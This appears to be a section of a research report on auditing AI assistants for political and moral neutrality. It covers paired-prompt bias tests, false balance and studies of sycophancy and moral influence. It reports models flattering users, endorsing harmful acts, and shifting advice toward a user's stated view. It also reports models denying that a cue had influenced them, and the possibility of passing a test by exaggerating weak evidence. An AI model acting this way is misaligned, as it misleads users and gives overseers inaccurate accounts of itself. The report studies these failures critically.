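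Even then, an assistant with no average effect anywhere would have an 80 per cent chance of passing in each country, and so only a 33 per cent chance of passing in all five. The researchers would need roughly 60 per cent more people to raise its chance to about 96 per cent in each country, and so to 80 per cent in all five.

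## Testing whether a system's answers are balanced

Most neutrality tests examine only the text of a system's answers, because an experiment with 13,000 participants could take months and a developer may release several models in that time. An auditor sends the system hundreds or thousands of requests, and another AI model grades the replies for signs of favouring one side. Almost all the results below concern answers about American politics, so they are at best indirect evidence about moral influence.

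### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues, who think full political neutrality is impossible, propose eight techniques for getting closer to it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system's behaviour across many answers, and one to all the AI systems in use. They judge each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (people's control over the information they get). The last column lists the qualities they think each technique lacks.

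| Level | Technique | What happens | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The system declines to answer | Utility, agency |
| Answer | Avoidance | It says something related but doesn't answer directly | Clarity, agency |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and says so | Safety, fairness |
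| System | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and topics alike | Agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases coexist | Safety, clarity |

These verdicts come from argument, not measurement. The formal definitions are also simple, and they show how much an auditor would still have to decide. Let M(x) be the output of system M for request x. Reasonable pluralism requires:

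M(x) = {y₁, y₂, …, yₘ}

Here the y's are all m reasonable viewpoints. Fisher and colleagues take the word "reasonable" from John Rawls, who left it vague on purpose, so the auditor has to decide which viewpoints qualify.

Uniform neutrality requires:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Under this technique, a system should give the same answer for K and L, two sets of background facts about either the user or the topic. For example, a user in a conservative state should get the same help with registering to vote as a user in a liberal one. But a system that told everybody that eating meat is wrong would also give uniform answers. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that uniform answers can be biased, so the technique does not seem enough to establish fairness.

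Neutrality through diversity requires the answers of n systems to vary by more than a threshold k:

Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k

Suppose an auditor scores three assistants from −10 (eating meat is fine) to +10 (eating meat is wrong) and sets k, the minimum variance needed to pass, at 5. Assistants at +1, +5 and +9 have a variance of 10.7 and pass, although all three oppose eating meat. Assistants at −2, 0 and +2 have a variance of 2.7 and fail. The auditor would also need to check the average score and how many people use each assistant.

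Some of the techniques are incompatible. A system can't both treat all users alike and mirror each user's bias, so a developer that claims to approximate neutrality should say which technique it uses.

### How ten models answered

Fisher and colleagues tested which of the four answer-level techniques models were using. Dai and Xiao describe this as a test of 9 models on 7,314 queries, but the published results cover 10 models, and the question sets add up to 7,374 prompts. The effective sample is smaller. Fisher's team worded each of 48 statements about human rights in 20 ways, but for nearly every model the published percentages for these questions are all multiples of 1/48, so each statement seems to have counted only once.

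On about 150 political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 presented several views 69 per cent of the time, and in another 21 per cent it took a side without saying so. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

To test whether answers are balanced, researchers first have to list the questions that don't need balanced answers, and this requires moral judgement. The researchers wanted direct answers to the human rights questions, which came from the United Nations' Universal Declaration. Claude gave several views 69 per cent of the time, and they counted this as a departure from the desired behaviour. Many people would agree with them, though Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the Declaration in 1948, partly because it objected to the right to change one's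 religion.

GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, which came closest to the desired behaviour. Two people checked 15 answers from each question set and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 75 per cent of the time on average. On the human rights questions, they agreed only half the time, so the figure for Claude is unreliable.

### Paired prompts

In a paired-prompt test, the auditor makes the same request from two opposed sides and compares the replies. On eating meat, the auditor might ask for a short essay arguing that it is wrong, then for one arguing that it is acceptable. These invented results show why the choice of measure matters:

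| Measure | Essay against meat | Essay defending meat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusals | 0 | 0 |
| Words | 310 | 300 |
| Reasons | 4 | 4 |
| Reasons backed by evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Caveats | 0 | 3 |

The system is balanced in how often it refuses, how long its essays are and how many reasons they give, but its evidence and caveats favour the case against meat. Tone could reveal further differences, for instance if one essay calls the animals "victims" and the other apologises whenever it calls them "livestock". The auditor should also repeat each request several times.

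The two requests also have to be opposite and comparable, which is difficult with moral claims. An essay arguing that eating meat is acceptable can succeed by rebutting objections, while an essay arguing that it is wrong has to establish a duty not to do it. The auditor might instead use "eating meat is good" as the opposing claim, but few people who eat meat would put their view that way. If the essays differ, the auditor must work out whether the model or the wording caused the difference.

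### How companies run these tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The prompts ask for essays, stories, jokes, analysis and opinions. A Claude model grades the replies to each pair for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records refusals and whether each reply acknowledges opposing views.

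The even-handedness scores in November 2025 were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic treats the top four as similar. That is sensible, because the Claude grader and a GPT-5 grader disagreed about 8 per cent of pairs, and these four models failed only 3 to 6 per cent. In a similar test, human graders agreed with each other less often than the two AI graders did, in 85 per cent of cases.

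The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6 in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, gives 98.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation), compared with 94.9 for its predecessor. Mythos 5.1 treated the two sides more equally in funny political stories and in attempts to convince the user, and it refused 2.1 per cent of requests, down from 5.1. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial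 on a machine-run news site, reports that Anthropic announced 99 per cent for three newer models in October. When scores are this high, the test can hardly distinguish one good model from another.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most.

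OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, up to a tenth of the political responses could show bias and the estimate would still be correct.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that the model refused fewer than 2 per cent of questions on debated political and social topics, and that it treated the two sides unequally in its refusals in under 1 per cent of cases. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused 9 per cent of requests. The figures needn't conflict, because the companies used different prompts. GPT-5 also did well on OpenAI's test and less well on Anthropic's, which includes many requests to argue for a side. A score means little unless the developer also publishes the prompts and grading instructions, as Anthropic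 has done.

All three companies tested their own models with tests they had designed themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI also used their own models as graders. A grader that shares a model's assumptions about what counts as neutral wording will tend to miss the places where those assumptions favour one side.

### What institutions ask for

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published the results of its tests as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The president's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

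Because of the word "intentionally", the order mainly requires neutrality of aim. A model that favoured one side because of its training text, without anyone intending it, could comply. The exception for visible judgements resembles output transparency. However, the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its own justification opposes one outlook.

Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear in October 2025 how companies could comply with the order. The later procurement memo mentions paired-prompt tests, which measure neutrality of treatment, so a developer could satisfy the order's rule about intentions and still do badly on the test an agency requests.

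In October 2026, OpenAI changed its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Its foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, as OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Within fixed limits, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of those values. This suggests treating users neutrally, so that a vegan and a butcher get equal help with their own projects. It doesn't by itself require the model to show either of them the other's arguments. OpenAI's 2025 test is stricter about politics, since coverage and reasoning should stay the same whatever the slant of the question. OpenAI also says that a user's personal settings change how ChatGPT communicates facts, but not the facts themselves.

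In its January 2026 constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic asks Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. This is also neutrality of treatment. Anthropic has also trained its models not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter" people's political views. That is a limit on influence, which Anthropic's paired-prompt test doesn't measure.

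None of these documents requires answers to have neutral effects, which few useful answers could achieve. But a user who reads that an assistant is 98 per cent even-handed may well assume that it won't push people towards one side, which the test doesn't show.

### From balanced text to balanced effects

Paired prompts can miss a system's effect on its users, because the grader reads both replies but each user usually reads only one. Suppose a system writes equally good essays for and against eating meat, and each essay moves its reader five points towards its conclusion. The system would pass a paired-prompt test. But if 900 people ask for the essay against meat and 100 ask for the defence, the average shift is (900 × 5 − 100 × 5) / 1,000 = 4 points against meat.

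In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness, but only 35 per cent of its replies acknowledged an opposing view. This suggests that most of its even-handedness came from writing one-sided replies of similar quality for both sides. That is reasonable when a user has asked for a persuasive essay, but the difference between the two scores is a reason to report them together.

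A one-sided answer can also leave average opinion unchanged. Suppose an assistant responds to every request for a beef recipe with a lecture on animal suffering. An audit of its text would rightly find it one-sided. But if half the readers are convinced and move three points against eating meat, while the other half resent the lecture and move three points in favor, the average stays the same. An auditor who inferred influence from the text would wrongly predict a shift in the average and miss that the lecture had moved readers' opinions further apart.

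Even a detailed reading of the text may not help predict its effect on people, as Akbulut and colleagues found when they counted manipulative cues. Nobody seems to have tested whether even-handedness scores predict changes in moral judgement. A researcher could randomly assign people to several models with different scores and compare the effects. Until then, a paired-prompt test is useful mainly for finding unequal treatment, which matters even if it doesn't change anyone's views.

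### False balance

Equal treatment can mislead people when one side lacks evidence. Suppose a father asks an AI assistant whether it is wrong to refuse a measles vaccine for his daughter. Some opponents say the vaccine causes autism, but large studies have found no sign of this. If the assistant gives the claim the same space and respect as the evidence against it, the father may conclude that scientists are divided and refuse the vaccine, and his daughter could catch measles. Fisher and colleagues call this problem "both-sidesism". They add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a system that pursues neutrality may have to include worse information.

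A paired-prompt test can encourage false balance. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in the two replies is similarly strong. When one side has much less evidence, an honest model will fail that check, and a model could pass by exaggerating the weak case or holding back the strong one. In the invented test on eating meat, evidence supported three of the reasons against it but only one of the reasons for it. An auditor can't tell whether that difference shows bias without knowing what evidence exists.

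Limiting an answer to true statements doesn't ensure balance either. Stray points out that such an answer can still deceive people by omitting important facts or choosing unrepresentative examples. He is also unsure how an assistant should answer questions about the shape of the earth. It would be tiresome to hedge such a well-supported fact every time, but he allows that presenting the best case for both sides might sometimes be right.

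It helps to audit facts and values separately. An auditor can check an answer about whether vaccines cause autism for accuracy alone. Whether parents may refuse a small risk to their own child when other children depend on widespread vaccination is a moral question, so the auditor can ask for a fair account of several views. Religious claims need a little more care, since an assistant can accurately explain that Jains avoid harming animals partly because of the effect on their karma without implying that science supports this belief.

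Deciding which moral questions need balance is harder. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and Fisher and colleagues give slavery as an example of a topic with little or no debate. A rule based on consensus gives the right result for slavery today, but it would have left out the views of the early abolitionists. The result also depends on whom the auditor counts, since people in a town of cattle farmers and a Jain community might each think the question of eating meat is settled, in opposite ways.

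### Moral questions with many sides

Paired prompts suit American politics because many issues there divide two large camps. People hold more than two positions on eating meat. Some object to all killing for food, and others only to factory farms. Many Hindus object particularly to beef. Observant Muslims and Jews care which animal the meat comes from and how it died. Some Buddhist monks may eat meat that people give them if nobody killed the animal for them. Mencius says a gentleman who has seen an animal alive can't bear to see it die, and so keeps away from the kitchen, but he doesn't say the gentleman stops eating meat.

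If auditors requested only essays defending "wrong" and "acceptable", the test would put Mencius, the Muslim and a man who has never thought about animals on the same side. The system could pass without describing what Mencius or the Muslim believes.

An auditor could extend the test by making a request on behalf of each position. Eight positions give 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs to compare. A test of Anthropic's size would grow from 1,350 pairs to 37,800, but the system would need to write only four times as many replies (10,800 instead of 2,700). Computing costs are therefore unlikely to prevent the larger test.

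The scoring would have to change, however, because an average over all pairs can hide bad treatment of one position. Suppose a system treats every position equally well except the Jain one, which it treats badly. With n positions, the Jain position appears in n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the system fails 2/n of them. With two positions, it fails the only pair. With eight it fails 25 per cent, and with 20 only 10 per cent. Going from two positions to 20 would raise the system's score from 0 to 90 per cent without improving its treatment of the Jain position. An auditor should report the result for the worst-treated position as well as the average.

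Someone who knows the Jain tradition also has to judge the Jain answer. A grader model with little information about it may treat two polite sentences on non-violence as a full account and score them as equal to a much richer answer about animal rights. Comparing the length and tone of the answers would catch some of these cases, but not a long, respectful answer that gets the tradition wrong.

Finally, a test of separate requests doesn't determine what the system should say when someone asks whether eating meat is wrong. If a 150-word answer covers eight positions, each gets about 19 words, which is too few to explain most of them. Fisher and colleagues warn that longer answers can overload readers. The assistant could describe three or four positions, say that there are others, and offer to explain them. It would still have to choose which to describe first, and an auditor could check many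 conversations to see whether it always leaves the same outlooks for later.

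## Agreement with users and influence in real conversations

An assistant that takes every user's side can seem neutral, because it treats people with opposite views equally well. Suppose a mother goes out with her colleagues without making dinner, and her 15-year-old son is furious. Each asks the same assistant who was at fault. It tells the son he had every right to be angry, and the mother that she had earned a night out. Both think the assistant was fair. Their average opinion of her conduct may not have changed, but each is now more certain of being right, which makes the quarrel harder to settle.

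### One quarrel told by both sides

Klem and Peters (2026) used similar quarrels to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each conflict, the forum had cleared one party. The models read an account from each side and judged whether its narrator was at fault. Klem and Peters counted it as moral sycophancy if a model cleared both narrators.

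DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3 per cent of pairs when the researchers used its API, the connection for software developers, but in only 43 per cent on the consumer website. For most models and measures, however, the consumer version was more sycophantic. In a recent review, 96 per cent of 113 studies of sycophancy had relied mainly on APIs, so published results may not describe the products the public uses.

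Clearing both narrators isn't always inconsistent. The models had only two labels to choose from, so clearing both was the only way to indicate that nobody was at fault. The two narrators can also ask about different acts. In Klem and Peters's example, the teenager asks whether it was wrong to get angry, while the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out for a "much-needed" evening. Someone could sensibly answer no to both questions.

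A stricter test would give the assistant the same facts and the same question from both people, and vary only who is asking and what that person values. The question here is whether the mother was wrong to go out:

| Who asks | Value the user states | Assistant that adapts to values | Sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Parents should cook for their children | Wrong | Not wrong |
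| Son | Parents should cook for their children | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mother | Teenagers should fend for themselves | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Son | Teenagers should fend for themselves | Not wrong | Wrong |

An assistant that adapts to a user's values will sometimes tell her that she fell short of them, whereas a sycophantic one gives whichever answer favours her. But adapting is not neutral in every sense. Someone who believes that parents owe their children dinner, whatever the family thinks, would say the adapting assistant got two of the four answers wrong.

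Kindness is also easily mistaken for sycophancy. Klem and Peters adapted their test from *ELEPHANT* (2025), which defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the image they want to present to others. One of its scores records whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026), a test designed not to penalise empathy, criticises this scoring because it counts warmth towards sycophancy. The FIGS researchers wrote cold replies that scored well on ELEPHANT, but most of these replies failed a separate check for suitable acknowledgement of the user. An assistant can tell the mother that she sounds exhausted and still say that she should have left something in the fridge.

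### How easily models change their verdicts

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether a model's moral judgement stays the same when only the conversation around a dilemma changes. None involved human users, so they did not measure how models influence people.

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations with four models. A scripted user described one of 200 dilemmas, gave a reason for acting and a reason against, and asked what to do. In some versions the user also said early on "I think I should" or "I think I should not". Another model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

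On a two-point scale, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models shifted towards the user's stated view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale. In individual cases the shift reached 1.5 points, or 75 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly.

The models also adjusted their reasoning. After the user stated a view, their replies more often contained language that justified it. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. An auditor who graded only the quality of the arguments might miss it, because a model can argue equally well for acting or not acting, depending on which the user prefers.

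Part of the shift may be defensible. The researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, and a user's opinion about what she should do is some evidence of her values. A model that adapted to those values would also move a little towards her view. The effect of order is harder to defend. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the user gave the reasons in separate messages, the models put more weight on the later one.

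A model can also look balanced until someone tries to sway it. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) test for this with an influence-pair audit in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. The model chooses between options A and B many times with no cue, with a cue towards A, and with a matching cue towards B. In one task, the model chooses which of two groups of people to save from death, and in one of the cues the user says which group they would prefer to save.

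The audit measures how far each cue changes the odds of the option it favours:

s(A) = ln(odds of A with cue towards A) − ln(odds of A with no cue)

s(B) = ln(odds of B with cue towards B) − ln(odds of B with no cue)

asymmetry = s(B) − s(A)

Suppose a model chooses each option half the time when there is no cue. A cue towards A raises its choice of A to 60 per cent, and a matching cue towards B raises its choice of B to 80 per cent. Then s(A) is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, s(B) is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, and the asymmetry is 0.98. This model would pass a test of balance that used no cues. But if half its users pushed towards A and half towards B, it would choose B (40 + 80) / 2 = 60 per cent of the time.

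Blandfort and colleagues tried this on five families of models. The cues shifted choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points in the life-saving task, 17.7 in a test of social stereotypes and 12.3 in everyday dilemmas. Repeating the test without a cue changed the results by 1.1 to 2.5 points, so chance explains little of the shift. In the first two tasks, about 40 per cent of the conditions that looked neutral without a cue were significantly easier to push in one direction than the other. In the everyday dilemmas, which are closest to what users ask about, the figure was 9 per cent.

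Some cues backfired, and in the life-saving task 17.7 per cent of the significant effects went against the cue. In 78 per cent of significant backfires, the model identified the cue when asked afterwards but denied that it had made any difference. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's own account of what influenced it.

How a user tells a story can also change a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 conflicts from the same Reddit forum and gave them to four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Trivial edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as change when the same question is asked again. Retelling the same events in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang, changed 24.3 per cent. These versions kept to the narrator's side of the story, so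 the results don't show how verdicts would change if the other party told it.

The four models did not simply agree with whatever users said about themselves. One man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, since caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the models blamed nobody. Replacing his final question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" led three of the four to blame him. Across all the conflicts, this change raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

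The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases when they had to begin with a verdict, but in only 9.2 per cent when they received just the story. Given only the story, they tended to offer support and practical advice instead. A test that demands a verdict can therefore make a model look stricter than its users would find it.

These experiments can show that two users would get different advice about the same facts, which is a failure of equal treatment, but not that either user would follow the advice.

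### Endorsement and the willingness to apologise

Studies of sycophancy also provide evidence about people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported a test of 11 models and two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The figures below come from that version.

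The researchers first counted how often the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher, which apparently means percentage points. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

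The last figure leaves out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the act. The typical model gave an explicit verdict on only about 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it openly endorsed the act in roughly one in ten of all the statements. However, readers may not see replies without a verdict as neutral, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

In the experiments, participants got replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In two of the experiments they imagined themselves in a conflict in which the Reddit forum had blamed them. In the third they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the endorsed group differed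 from the other:

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are on moral judgement and intentions, but there is also some evidence about what people would say to the other person. When participants wrote messages, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after an endorsing one. Neither the reply's tone nor its supposed author significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

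Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher and often described the models that gave these replies as "objective" or "fair". This supports the concern about surveying users only on their own conversations.

The experiments had no group without advice, so the 1.04-point difference could come from the agreeable model making people more confident, the critical model making them doubt themselves, or both. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame, so some participants may have owed no apology.

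The experiments also did not include both parties to the same quarrel. Researchers could recruit couples or flatmates who have quarrelled, and randomly assign each pair either to discuss the quarrel separately with an assistant or to think about it alone. If the assistant moved the two people's views further apart, it would have strengthened what each person already believed. A similar design could test whether sycophancy is why talking with AI failed to bring Democrats and Republicans closer together in DeliberationBench.

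### Moral delegation in 1.5 million conversations

Users can also ask an assistant to make moral judgements for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such requests in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They describe a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they used four levels:

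| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the user clarify her own values or offers several perspectives | It asks what matters most to her in a friendship |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for a moral opinion | It tells her once that ghosting a date was disrespectful |
| Moderate | The user regularly checks with the assistant what is right | She asks repeatedly whether she was selfish about her sister's wedding |
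| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | She says she trusts its judgement more than her own |

The scheme also counts some firm reassurance as acceptable support, such as telling a woman who has just discovered an affair that she wasn't stupid to miss it. It also treats agreeing with a user's own value judgements as acceptable, so it excludes much of the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues studied. If the mother says she deserved her night out and the assistant agrees, the scheme records no distortion of her values. Calling her son manipulative would count as a distortion, because the assistant would be adding a moral judgement of its own.

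Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations that had little to do with the subject. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the remaining 110,233 and summarised the relevant behaviour. The researchers then grouped similar summaries, which let them study patterns without reading people's conversations.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 such conversations daily. The researchers analysed 7,883 conversations at the moderate or severe level, about one in 190 of the total. In these, the assistant most often judged the character of someone in the user's life, with labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with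 moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

The validation was thin, with one person rating 50 conversations on seven scales (350 ratings). Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as that person 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is easy to reach with only four levels, since a classifier that called everything "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe cases. In another check, the first filter discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations in which the full classifier found moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion.

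Classification errors matter more when the behavior being measured is rare. If one conversation in 2,000 were truly severe, and the classifier wrongly rated another one in 2,000 as severe, half of its severe ratings would be wrong. A check of 50 conversations could not detect an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise estimates.

The researchers found no conversation in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. This is very weak evidence that it never happened, because their method could detect a case only if the user expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation, and they had no real examples to test the classifier on.

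### Whose values are authentic?

The scheme defines distortion as a change in someone's moral judgements, but its levels mainly describe how much that person relies on the assistant. It would probably give a rating of severe to a user who asks 40 times whether she is a good person, even if she finishes with the opinion she started with. If one well-chosen question changed a user's whole view of what she owes her father, the scheme would rate this as "none". The rates therefore measure delegation, which may or may not lead to moral influence.

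Sharma and colleagues hold that values are personal and that people must discover their own. Communitarians may reject this because they think people get their values from a community and are accountable to it for them. Suppose a devout man tells the assistant that he feels torn between his career and his frail mother. The assistant keeps asking what he himself wants, and he eventually decides that his career matters more. Under the scheme, these questions would count as good support. His family might say that the assistant had taught him to treat his own wishes as the authority on what he owes his mother.

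The scheme also lists asking to be told what one's values should be as a sign of severe distortion, though the Orthodox man who consults his rabbi asks for something similar. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be healthy, as when children follow their parents' guidance. But a communitarian would want the assistant to refer the devout man to his relatives or his priest rather than back to himself.

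Regret is also a poor test of authenticity. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and said things like "it wasn't me". But a user may regret a harsh message only because it started an argument. And if an assistant had completely changed a user's values, the user might not regret it, because they would judge the change by their new values.

### What monitoring and experiments can each detect

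Monitoring real conversations can reveal problems that are too rare for an experiment to detect reliably. If one conversation in 10,000 involves severe delegation, an experiment in which 1,713 people each have one conversation has only about a 16 per cent chance of including at least one case. Monitoring also covers people in crisis, whom researchers could not ethically expose to a risky chatbot, and conversations with 200 or more exchanges.

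Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations users had rated, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, because users had become more willing to confide in them, or because different people were giving ratings.

Monitoring also can't show what an assistant causes. People who ask whether their partner is abusive may already be close to leaving, so a break-up after the conversation doesn't show that the assistant caused it. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Because everybody answers the same questions afterwards, it can also detect changes that users never mention, such as the mother's growing certainty that her son is unreasonable.

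Privacy limits what monitoring can reveal about moral neutrality. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and could not follow users across conversations. They also noticed that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. To find out whether an assistant serves Muslims and Jains equally well, an auditor would need to know which users belong to each group. Few companies should collect that information, and guessing it from conversations would be intrusive and often wrong.

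Volunteers could supply some of what is missing. Researchers might recruit several thousand people who agree to share any conversations they have with an assistant over six months, give a random half access to it, and survey everyone about their moral views and religion during that time. But people who know a researcher may read their conversations will probably not mention their most shameful quarrels, so monitoring ordinary users would still be the better way to learn how the assistant responds to those.
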